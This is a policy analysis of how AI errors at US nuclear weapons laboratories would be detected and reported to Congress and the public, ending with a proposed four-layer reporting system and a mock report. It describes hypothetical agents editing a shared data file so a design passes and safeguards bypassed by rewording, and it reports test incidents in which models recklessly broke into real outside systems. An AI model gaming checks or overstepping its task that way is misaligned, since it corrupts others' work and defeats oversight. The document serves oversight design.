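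Members can also ask questions in public letters. Kaptur and Murray, the senior Democrats on the two energy and water subcommittees, did that in November when they asked the inspector general about Project Velocity. A public letter doesn't oblige NNSA to answer publicly, but voters can see that members asked.

Congress is therefore entitled to know nearly everything about AI in the weapons laboratories. Williams promised the Senate committee briefings and records on request, and the Atomic Energy Act requires DOE to provide information without being asked. But none of the provisions in the 2026 act or the 2027 drafts described here requires NNSA to report how its staff use commercial models, how often the models are wrong, or what checks are in place. The closest provision is the proposed list of other transaction agreements, which would show what NNSA bought and from whom.

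Defenders can fairly reply that the committees may have covered all of this in secret. The chair of a strategic forces subcommittee could largely settle the point at an open hearing by asking Williams whether NNSA has briefed the subcommittee on errors by commercial models and, if so, when. The answers should not reveal any information about warheads.

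## Whether failures would come to light

NNSA can brief Congress only on errors that somebody noticed and recorded. DOE's public rules do not appear to define an AI incident at the weapons laboratories. A workable definition is an event in which a model, or a safeguard around it, causes harm or would have caused harm if nobody had stepped in. This definition includes a mistake that a reviewer caught, but not an obviously silly answer that the user ignored.

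These four hypothetical examples show the range:

- **Wrong result:** o3 gives an engineer the wrong expansion rate for a foam cushion, and the engineer uses it in a design calculation.
- **Leak:** A model summarizes a document for someone who has a Q clearance but no permission to see that kind of weapons data.
- **Agent beyond its task:** An AI agent looking for a lighter bracket edits a shared file of material strengths so that its design passes.
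- **Failed safeguard:** A tester finds that people can get around a filter on the model by rewording their questions.

DOE has three reporting systems that might capture these failures. Occurrence reports cover accidents and unsafe conditions, security incident reports cover mishandled secrets, and cyber incident reports cover computer attacks and misuse. DOE set up all three before the laboratories had frontier models. Their details may change, because Project Velocity is rewriting many of the department's directives.

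### A wrong number in a calculation

The engineer probably wouldn't notice the wrong expansion rate, because it would look like any other number. A reviewer might catch the error by checking a handbook, or a test might show the foam pressing too hard on the part next to it. The laboratory would then correct the calculation and perhaps log a quality problem in its own tracking system. Unless the form had a field for the number's source, the entry would look the same as one for a typing mistake.

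The error probably wouldn't lead to an occurrence report. Contractors must file these reports for events such as injuries, fires, radioactive contamination and breaches of a nuclear facility's safety rules. Managers can also report other events they think matter for safety, but few would do so for a wrong number a colleague had already corrected. The reports go into an unclassified database meant mainly for DOE and its contractors, so even a filed report might not reach the public.

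If nobody caught the error and the foam went into a warhead, a routine inspection might find the damage years later. The laboratories would then open a significant finding investigation, their formal process for possible defects in the stockpile. Congress would probably hear about a serious defect, since Williams promised prompt notice of significant problems. But by then investigators might be unable to learn that the number had come from o3.

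### A mistake that endangers workers

Outsiders have a better chance of hearing about a mistake that affects a building. Suppose a model miscalculates how much plutonium workers at Los Alamos can safely keep in one glovebox, the sealed cabinet where they handle it. If workers then exceeded the real limit, the laboratory would have to file an occurrence report, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could investigate.

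Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the Department of Energy (DOE) independent advice on protecting workers and the public at its defense nuclear facilities. The board can inspect sites, demand information and hold public hearings. It can't order DOE to fix anything, but it publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy has to accept or reject them publicly. Its inspectors at Los Alamos also write weekly reports, which the board posts online. They could mention an AI mistake in one of those reports without revealing anything about a warhead.

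The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work. The board can see weapons information it needs for its work on facilities, but it couldn't take up the foam cushion as a flaw in a warhead.

The board is also short of members. It is supposed to have five, with no more than three from one party, and it needs three for a quorum. Vacancies left it without a quorum in 2025. Staff can keep inspecting without a quorum, but formal recommendations normally need a board vote.

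### A leak between compartments

DOE divides some of its most sensitive weapons data into categories called sigmas, each of which requires separate permission. Sigma 14 covers ways that someone might set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. If a model can search a shared library, it might use a Sigma 14 document to answer an engineer's ordinary question about maintenance. An engineer who saw the document's marking would know to report it, but if the model left the marking out of its summary, the engineer might not realize anything had gone wrong.

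DOE's rules would clearly cover the leak once someone reported it. The laboratory would open an inquiry into the leak as an "incident of security concern" and would tell NNSA if it was serious. The Secretary of Energy must notify the armed services committees within 30 days of any compromise of classified information that the secretary considers likely to significantly harm national security. A leak from one cleared engineer's files to another's might not meet that standard.

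The public usually hears about a security incident only if something happens outside the site. In October 2006, police searching a trailer in a drug raid found classified Los Alamos documents that a worker had taken home. The following year DOE proposed fines totaling $3.3 million against the laboratory's former and current operating contractors and published the notices. Police would not find a leak that stayed on Venado, though DOE could still publish a fine if it decided to punish the contractor.

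### An agent that goes beyond its task

The edited file of material strengths is more dangerous than a single wrong answer, because every engineer who uses the file would get the false number. Someone might notice if an old design gave a different result than before. A system administrator could find the change in the logs, but might have no reason to look. If the agent was working through the account of an engineer who had permission to edit the file, the edit would look routine.

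If an engineer has authority to edit a file, and the engineer's AI agent edits it without being told to, it's unclear whether the edit would count as a cyber incident. Federal law defines an incident as something that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority", or that breaks a security or acceptable-use policy. A laboratory could settle the question by writing a rule that an agent may change only the files named in its task. Any other edit would then break the laboratory's policy, and staff would know to report it.

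The laboratory reports cyber incidents to NNSA and DOE response teams. An agency has seven days to tell several congressional committees about an incident it judges to be major. One altered file probably wouldn't qualify unless it had affected a lot of work. There is no general duty to tell the public.

### A safeguard that doesn't work

A tester at the laboratory would probably report a weak filter to whoever maintains it. If OpenAI found the same weakness in the public version of o3, it might fix that version and publish a description. It could also warn Los Alamos, but its agreement with the laboratory would determine whether it had to. Outsiders might then read about the flaw without knowing that the laboratory's copy had it too.

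The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology support the voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws. A laboratory could presumably report a flaw if it also existed in the public model and the report contained no secrets, but the program would not require it to do so.

In all four examples, somebody at the laboratory has to recognize the problem and decide to report it. Outsiders are most likely to hear about a failure if it endangers workers or lets secrets leave the site. Ordinary design errors are the hardest to find out about, but they matter most for judging whether designers can rely on the models.

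### What an employee may report

If the reviewer who caught the foam error found ten more like it and Triad's managers ignored them, the reviewer could go to DOE's employee concerns office. DOE also has a formal process for staff who disagree with a technical decision, but it covers only environmental, safety and health issues, so it suits the glovebox case better than the foam error.

A law written for DOE's defense programs lets contractor employees give classified information to a member of a congressional committee that oversees the work, a committee aide with the right clearance, the inspector general or the FBI. They must protect the information while doing so and reasonably believe that it is direct evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress. Ten wrong numbers from a model don't fit any of these categories.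 A manager's refusal to look into them might be gross mismanagement, but the reviewer would have to risk reporting it before knowing whether anyone else agreed.

Other rules protect contractor employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. None of them lets an employee give Restricted Data to a reporter, an outside scientist or a watchdog group, and doing so could be a crime. A reviewer could safely tell the public only what classification officials had cleared.

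The protections also don't always work. In 2002 Los Alamos fired Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, who had been investigating theft at the laboratory. They took their story to the press and Congress. Within weeks the laboratory's director had resigned, and the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos, had rehired both men. Their case shows that insiders can expose a failure, but theft of ordinary property is far easier to discuss publicly than a flaw in a warhead calculation.

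GAO reported in 2016 that DOE had issued only two violation notices to contractors for retaliation in 20 years. Staff at a weapons laboratory depend on their security clearances, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of decisions to deny or revoke a clearance. An employee who lost a Q clearance after complaining could find it very hard to prove why, and might not be able to work in the field again.

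### The Pentagon's proposed incident program

Congress is considering a reporting system designed for AI incidents at the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee included it as section 1501 in its May 2026 draft of H.R. 8800, the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley called it the first program of its kind but found many of the details vague.

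The section became 1502 in the version that the committee sent to the full House in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That version defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its authorized parameters or approved guardrails
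- materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
- fails to respond when an operator tries to disengage it
- could foreseeably have caused significant harm of these kinds
- raises concerns about control and autonomy

After the May draft, the committee added the items on disengagement and on control. It also added the phrase about authorized parameters, which would cover an agent that edits a file outside its task. A separate definition of vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that could affect a mission, compromise a system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behavior, and the filter in the example would fit it. All four hypothetical incidents would probably count if they happened at the Pentagon, although officials could argue about whether an error caught in a design office was serious enough.

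Staff would have to report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to an official chosen by the Secretary of Defense. The bill sets no deadline in days, but Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill does, though mostly for companies and more dramatic failures. The official would decide whether each problem needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct it and confirm that any fixes in it were in place before using the system operationally again.

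The program would also have to give analysts timely access to logs and information about the model, which could make it much easier to trace a wrong number to its source. One of the program's stated purposes is to find failures that arise from people and machines working together, such as an engineer trusting a model too readily.

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel, but the bill would shield them only from retaliation by the Department of Defense. It doesn't clearly stop a private employer from punishing a worker who reports a problem, so the worker might have to rely on other laws for protection.

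The bill would require the Pentagon to send the congressional defense committees an annual report from 2027 through 2031. The report would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, describe trends and corrective actions, and explain any case in which a service member died or was hurt. It would have to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, but nobody would have to publish it. The same bill would require the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of a study of US policy in Somalia, and the committee could have included the same requirement for the AI report.

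The program wouldn't reach NNSA, because it covers AI systems "within the Department of Defense" and NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy. Delivering a warhead to the Air Force wouldn't change that, because the program covers AI systems in use at the Pentagon, not parts designed with AI elsewhere. The Pentagon's official could issue alerts, and one might reach Los Alamos if both used the same model, but the section doesn't require that.

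Extending the program to NNSA would take fairly little drafting. The same bill already authorizes NNSA's defense work, and the annual reports would go to committees that also oversee NNSA. The definitions could stay almost as they are, but Congress would have to name an NNSA official to receive reports and decide how to handle Restricted Data.

It is uncertain whether the program will become law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the House allowed up to 320 floor amendments before it passed the bill in July, so the text may have changed since June. The bill was apparently still unfinished on 6 October, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

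### What the companies disclosed in 2026

AI failures sometimes come to light because a company reports them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

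Anthropic blamed the faulty setup in part, but also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate incident reported by UK government testers.

Meta and Google had similar problems. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models had entered a real company's system (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported a similar confirmation from Google in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

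These disclosures are good evidence that developers can publicly describe a serious failure, including what the model did and why they think it happened. They are much weaker evidence of how many failures stay hidden, because outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies missed or kept private.

The tests are also weak evidence of how often a model might misbehave at a weapons laboratory, because the models were told to attack computers, while a designer asks for a part that meets a specification. But an agent that pursues its task recklessly could cause trouble in either setting, for instance by editing a file so that a bracket it designed passes a check. The tests also show that people can wrongly believe a model is isolated. Los Alamos presumably checks the isolation of Venado far more carefully than a company checks a test environment, and an auditor could confirm that without publishing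 a network diagram.

The biggest difference is who could notice a failure. When a model breaks into a company's system, the company has its own logs and reasons to complain, and anyone can find a malicious package in a public repository. An agent on an air-gapped machine would leave traces only on government computers, and there would be no outside victim.

### Would publicity discourage reporting?

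A defender of the present arrangement could answer that more publicity would only make staff keep quiet. Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach those at TWA.

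The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details, then puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

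The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. People will evidently report mistakes in large numbers even when strangers can read about them, if the reports don't expose them to punishment. This doesn't prove that publication discourages no one, because there is no secret version of the system to compare it with. Some pilots may stay silent, and others may file mainly for protection from punishment. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals also can't show how common a mistake is.

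The defender is right that publishing names or identifying details would probably discourage reports, but the aviation system publishes what happened while keeping the reporter's identity confidential. The House's AI program calls for non-punitive reporting and methods drawn from established safety reporting programs, but not for a public database like aviation's.

Anonymity would be harder to protect at a weapons laboratory than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into the same airports, but perhaps six people work on a particular foam cushion, so their colleagues could guess who filed a report. A classification review would have to remove the component as well as the name, which would sometimes leave the account too vague for others to learn much from it. Staff would also need someone outside their chain of command to receive the reports, as NASA does for pilots.

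## Reports that would disclose scope, incidents and safeguards without secrets

Pilots can describe their mistakes in a public database because few of those mistakes involve secrets, but much of the work at a weapons laboratory does. The government has still published summaries of several closely guarded subjects, and the history of those summaries is a fair guide to what it could publish about AI.

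### Secrets the government has already summarized

The current size of the US nuclear arsenal was secret until May 2010, when the Obama administration announced that the stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Its fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), described openness about such numbers as important to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, noted that the Federation of American Scientists had come within 87 warheads of the figure in a February 2009 estimate. That error was less than 2 percent, so rival intelligence services probably learned little from the announcement.

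NNSA publishes yearly totals for the stockpile and for dismantled warheads, but no breakdown by type or location. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* noted that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads in the year to September 2019, and suggested that the increase might reflect the W76-2, a new low-yield warhead that had entered production that February. Even a total can therefore support the kind of inference at issue in the mosaic argument, although the W76-2 program was already public. The total also let outsiders ask about an increase that officials had not explained.

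Officials release warhead totals by choice, so they can stop. The first Trump administration withheld them for three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the administration's stated reason was to protect efforts to deter nuclear-armed adversaries. The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021. It later rejected the federation's requests for newer figures, but then released them. The latest total NNSA appears to have published is 3,748 warheads, for September 2023.

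Statistics on intelligence surveillance have appeared more reliably, probably because a law requires them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published them every year since 2014, according to its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. ODNI (2026) released the 13th edition on 1 April. The law, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the number of court orders for several kinds of surveillance and a good-faith estimate of how many people or organizations they targeted. The targets' names stay secret, and certain estimates below 500 appear only as "fewer than 500". If some agencies can't provide one of the required estimates, the director must publish a statement explaining when a full count will be possible. Congress could impose the same duty on a laboratory that kept poor records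 of AI use.

Officials don't seem to have publicly identified any harm from publishing the stockpile totals or the surveillance statistics. Classified files could contain evidence of harm, but officials with access to those files have continued to publish the statistics.

Companies that receive secret national security orders may also publish figures, but only in numerical bands. The statutory text on FindLaw allows four formats. In one, a company reports several kinds of order separately, twice a year, in bands of 1,000. Another allows bands of 100, but the company must combine all the orders into one total and wait a year to publish it. The lowest band always starts at zero, so "0–99" could mean 99 orders or none. Orders for a new product stay out of some of the figures for 540 days. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers, but in 2023 a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument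 that such numbers could help adversaries work out which services were under surveillance.

The nearest precedent for incident reports is the Pentagon's public list of nuclear weapon accidents. An explosion at a Titan II missile silo in Arkansas in September 1980 led the Pentagon to prepare the list, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents and includes the definition of "accident" that officials used. The Air Force had first summarized 26 of the accidents in 1977. None of the 32 caused even a partial nuclear explosion. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute reused the material in a course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons, so the releases were useful to the military as well as to its critics.

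The summaries left out much. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) notes that the official count rose from 17 in 1968 to 32 in 1980 but still omitted four accidents during Thor missile launches in 1962. The Pentagon had told reporters about at least two of them at the time. An internal military list, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, runs to 225 pages and includes lesser incidents. A commentary printed with the summaries in 1981, in *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980*, called them "incomplete, uneven, and vague". Nobody appears to have shown that the summaries helped an enemy.

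NNSA's Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan is a precedent for splitting a report into public and classified parts. The Department of Energy posts the public text on NNSA's page of frequently requested documents, while details of the stockpile go to Congress in a classified annex. The public text has caused no known harm. Similarly, GAO published an unclassified summary of a secret briefing on plutonium aging that it gave the House Armed Services Committee. For AI, this arrangement would let officials describe a problem publicly in general terms and still tell a committee which warhead it affected.

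### Proposals for reporting on national security AI

Nobody appears to have published a complete reporting plan for commercial AI in the weapons laboratories. The proposals from Tri-Valley CAREs, Deeks and the House Armed Services Committee each cover part of such a plan.

In October 2026 Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, also proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". The government plans to give these partners, mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, early access to some frontier models, but it has not said how a company qualifies. The administration has also been slow to publish its framework for testing frontier models, which it still had not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

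### A system with four layers

Congress could combine these ideas and precedents in a reporting system for the weapons laboratories. The deadlines and penalties here are only a reasonable starting point.

| Layer | Contents | Author | Recipient | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public yearly summary | Models, users, task categories, incidents by severity, safeguards tested | Each laboratory's operating contractor, with NNSA's approval | Anyone | NNSA can't spend part of its AI budget until it publishes the summary |
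| Classified annex | The same subjects by weapons program, with exact counts and full accounts of serious incidents | The contractor and NNSA | Congressional defense committees, GAO and the inspector general | The same budget condition |
| Incident notices | Model and version, kind of task, known effects, work that may contain the error | The contractor | NNSA and other laboratories with the same model within 72 hours; committees within seven days if serious | NNSA cuts the contractor's fee for late or missing notices |
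| Independent review | Checks on a sample of answers, tests of safeguards, a list of refused requests | Scientists with clearances who don't work for NNSA, its contractors or the developer | Committees, with an unclassified summary for the public | Congress can withhold money if the laboratory refuses access |

The public summary and the classified annex should have the same headings. If the summary reported nine incidents of moderate severity, a committee aide with a Q clearance could look for nine accounts in the annex and ask about any that were missing. Voters would know that the aide could check the summary this way, even though they couldn't do so themselves.

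Officials would sometimes have good reason to leave something out of the summary. Under surveillance law, the intelligence director can withhold an important court opinion for security reasons, but must then publish an unclassified statement about its legal significance. Since 2024 the director has also had to finish reviewing each opinion for release within 180 days. A similar rule could require NNSA to state publicly which heading it had left blank and which official had approved the omission.

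Incident notices need to be short, because staff may know very little after 72 hours. If o3 had given an engineer the wrong expansion rate for a foam, the first notice might contain only the model version, the kind of calculation and a warning to check similar work. Livermore and Sandia could then search their files while Los Alamos investigated. If the fault seemed to be in the model, the developer should get a version of the notice without Restricted Data.

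Without a penalty, NNSA might treat a missed report as a minor lapse. Congress could withhold 5 percent of the $600 million that Williams said NNSA spends on AI, or $30 million, until the report is published. That is enough to get managers' attention without stopping the program. But appropriators might not want to enforce the penalty, since it could delay work they had just funded.

### Who could review the laboratories' claims

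The public can't inspect the annex, so its confidence in the summary would depend heavily on the reviewers. They would need clearances, technical skill, access to the models and some protection from the agency they were reviewing. No existing candidate has all of these.

JASON, a group of scientists that has advised the government since 1960, has the most relevant experience. Congress ordered it to study plutonium aging, and it finished in March 2026. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reported its conclusion that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON also encouraged NNSA to keep building the capacity to make new pits, in case problems appeared later. Both sides of the dispute over pit production could therefore cite its findings.

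The public had to wait for them. The cover of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) describes the executive summary as unclassified but limits distribution to NNSA and its contractors. In July NNSA supplied a copy of the summary with all the findings blanked out, citing a FOIA exemption that protects internal deliberations, not one for classified information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* objected that JASON's two earlier analyses of plutonium aging had come with public summaries. NNSA released the unredacted summary on 7 August but kept the full report secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) called the release a win for transparency.

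JASON's scientists may have reached their conclusions independently, but NNSA controlled when the public could read them. A law on AI reviews could fix that by setting a publication date for the unclassified summary. JASON also depends on government customers for its work. The Pentagon ended its main contract with the group in 2019, and NNSA stepped in to keep it going.

The federal government's AI testing center has more relevant expertise but is less clearly independent. The Commerce Department runs it under its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, said the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might soften the center's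 findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought the closer relationship could bring the center more influence and money.

The center also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its staff could help design tests for the laboratories' models, but the center is a poor choice to guarantee a public report because it no longer publishes its own work.

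Reviewers could also come from the federally funded research centers that Liu suggested for classified AI tests. These centers work mainly for the Pentagon, and the article names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. All four have worked on AI, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which helps keep them independent of AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. MITRE runs another of the four centers and also manages JASON, so a panel that drew on both that center and JASON would be less varied than it looked.

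Reviewers also need access, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recent experience suggests that a legal right to it may not be enough. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the people, places and information it considers necessary, and requires it to tell Congress twice a year about requests the Secretary of Energy has denied. In July, the board reported eight explicit denials in six months and described its access problems as the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

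One stalled review concerned electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive. The board's staff asked for 33 documents, but in March NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. In April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told the Secretary of Energy that the law doesn't let the department make that decision for the board.

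NNSA's position has some merit. The board's remit covers defense nuclear facilities, and NNSA said that some of the meetings it had closed to the board's staff largely concerned other buildings or unfinished decisions. Some DOE officials also blamed unanswered requests on the board's lack of a quorum, an explanation the board rejected. The board had been down to one member since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). GAO had warned that a long vacancy would leave the board able to offer "only nonbinding advice", The Spokesman-Review reported.

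The public knows about the dispute because the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes its reports. Even its routine monthly update on the Nevada test site, *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), mentions a recent trend of denials. Publishing refusals is therefore worth copying, but it didn't get the board the documents it requested. For AI reviews, Congress could make funding conditional on access and define their scope broadly enough that NNSA couldn't exclude a model by disputing jurisdiction.

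The best arrangement would probably be a small panel of AI specialists and retired weapons designers, with staff from a research center outside NNSA. Committee leaders from both parties could choose the members for fixed terms, and Congress could fund the panel separately from NNSA's budget. The panel would still depend on Congress, but a single official couldn't easily dismiss it, cut its funding or withhold its findings.

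### A one-page report for an invented laboratory

Juniper Flat National Laboratory doesn't exist, and neither does its AI supplier, Northwater. Its public report for 2027 might look like this:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models on classified computers | Northwater Tern 4, January to August; Tern 5, from September |
| Active users | 1,250–1,499 |
| Answers given | 100,000–124,999 |
| Task categories | Searching old records; writing simulation code; setting up simulations; proposing component shapes |
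| Minor incidents (caught before anyone relied on the result) | 61 |
| Moderate incidents (reached finished work) | 9 |
| Severe incidents (affected a weapon in service, injured someone or seriously compromised secrets) | 0 |
| Independent check of 2,000 random answers | 24 wrong, of which 3 had reached finished work uncorrected |
| Human review | Reviewers caught 170 of 200 errors that testers planted in practice documents |
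| Limits on access to data | Testers found one weakness; the laboratory fixed it and passed a second test |
| Limits on AI agents | Passed |
| Independence of later checks | No test this year |
| Reviewers' access | The laboratory granted 13 of 14 requests |

None of the report's entries describes a warhead, but a reader learns much more from them than from a press release that calls a model "trusted." Human reviewers missed 15 percent of the planted errors, which is a serious finding if a laboratory relies on reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. The laboratory also hasn't tested whether its later checks are independent of the model, which ought to worry a committee because Tern both writes simulation code and proposes component shapes.

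Before adding any of these lines to a real report, officials could ask whether the government has already published something similar, whether the information would help a rival, and whether an overseer would act on it.

| Subject | Already published? | Help to a rival | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names and versions | Yes, for o3 at Los Alamos and Llama at Livermore | Some, since an attacker could study the public version for flaws | Ask whether the laboratory has received the developer's warnings |
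| Users and answers in bands | Not for these models, though surveillance reports give national totals | Very little | Compare the amount of use with the number of people checking it |
| Task categories | Yes, for Aires Tide | Some, if a new category appears when a secret program starts | Ask for tests of the riskiest tasks |
| Incidents by severity | Accident summaries are the nearest equivalent | Little, without the component or program | Read the full accounts in the annex |
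| Errors in random answers | No | Little, because the figure combines many kinds of work | Ask NNSA what error rate it accepts |
| Safeguards tested | General rules only, at Livermore | Considerable, if the weakness still exists | Withhold money until the laboratory fixes and retests them |
| Reviewers' access | Yes, in the Safety Board's reports | None | Question the official who refused |
| Incidents by type of warhead | No | Considerable | Investigate the affected program |

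The last subject fails. If the laboratory reported one incident involving each of three warheads and 12 involving a fourth, a foreign analyst would have reason to look for a problem with the fourth. The stockpile totals also leave out warhead types, so officials couldn't cite an earlier release. A committee would want the breakdown and could get it in the classified annex.

A subject can also be safe to disclose but useless to overseers. NNSA has published the number of processors in Venado, but few overseers would act differently if they learned that the machine had 100 more. The report has room for only so many figures, and it could give the error rate instead.

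Delaying publication could reduce the risk of disclosing model names, task categories and safeguards. The laboratory could report a weakness only after fixing it. It could also wait to name a new category of work publicly, as companies must delay reporting orders for a new product, but tell the committees immediately. A delay of 540 days would probably be too long for most AI uses, since the laboratory might have replaced the model by then.

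### Whether the numbers would mislead

Bands can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. With bands of 1,000, Juniper Flat could go from 1,010 users to 1,990 without changing its entry, while growth from 1,995 to 2,005 would move it into a higher band. The invented report's bands of 250 would reveal most of the first change. Wide bands are even worse for judging error rates. If a laboratory reported 12 incidents and "10,000–99,999 answers", the true rate could be from about 0.012 to 0.12 percent.

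The reports should also list zero separately. The surveillance bands deliberately conceal zeros, because a target who learned that a company had received no orders could infer that its service was safe to use. Nobody could exploit a laboratory's statement that it had no severe AI incidents in the same way, and voters would want to know whether there were none or 99.

Exact numbers can mislead too. In 2022 ODNI reported that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million searches for information about Americans in 2021. More than half were connected with foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure, and ODNI later changed its counting method. A laboratory's report should therefore have room to explain unusual figures briefly, and it should recalculate earlier years' figures if a definition changes.

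Defenders and critics of the present arrangement might both worry that the summary would become publicity. NNSA would prefer to lead with the 170 planted errors that reviewers caught, while Tri-Valley CAREs would lead with the 30 they missed. A fixed form can't prevent this, but it makes their claims easier to check. Congress should prevent the laboratory from dropping a subject from the summary after a bad year. The reviewers should write their own statement, and NNSA could publish its reply separately.

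Requiring reports to cover fixed subjects wouldn't stop a laboratory from playing down individual incidents. Managers could call a moderate incident minor by arguing that nobody had really relied on the incorrect number. The reviewers would need to read a sample of the incident files and publish how often they disagreed with the laboratory's ratings.

The most serious objection to counting incidents is that it rewards laboratories for not reporting them. A laboratory that looked hard for errors and reported 70 could seem less safe than one that barely looked and reported two. NNSA would make this worse by paying the contractor more for a low count, so the penalty should apply only to late or missing notices. Staff would also need the confidentiality and protection from punishment that pilots have when they report errors.

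The random check can detect errors that staff don't report. At Juniper Flat, reviewers found three uncorrected errors in finished work among 2,000 answers, a rate of 0.15 percent. Across at least 100,000 answers, that rate suggests about 150 such errors, while staff reported nine. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be as low as 30 or as high as several hundred.

A committee that saw only the nine reported errors might conclude that the laboratory had few problems. If it also saw the sample, it would have reason to suspect that staff were missing most errors or not reporting them, and it could ask the reviewers to find out which. If the count rose to 90 the next year while the error rate in the sample stayed the same, it would probably mean that staff had become better at reporting errors, not that the model had become worse.
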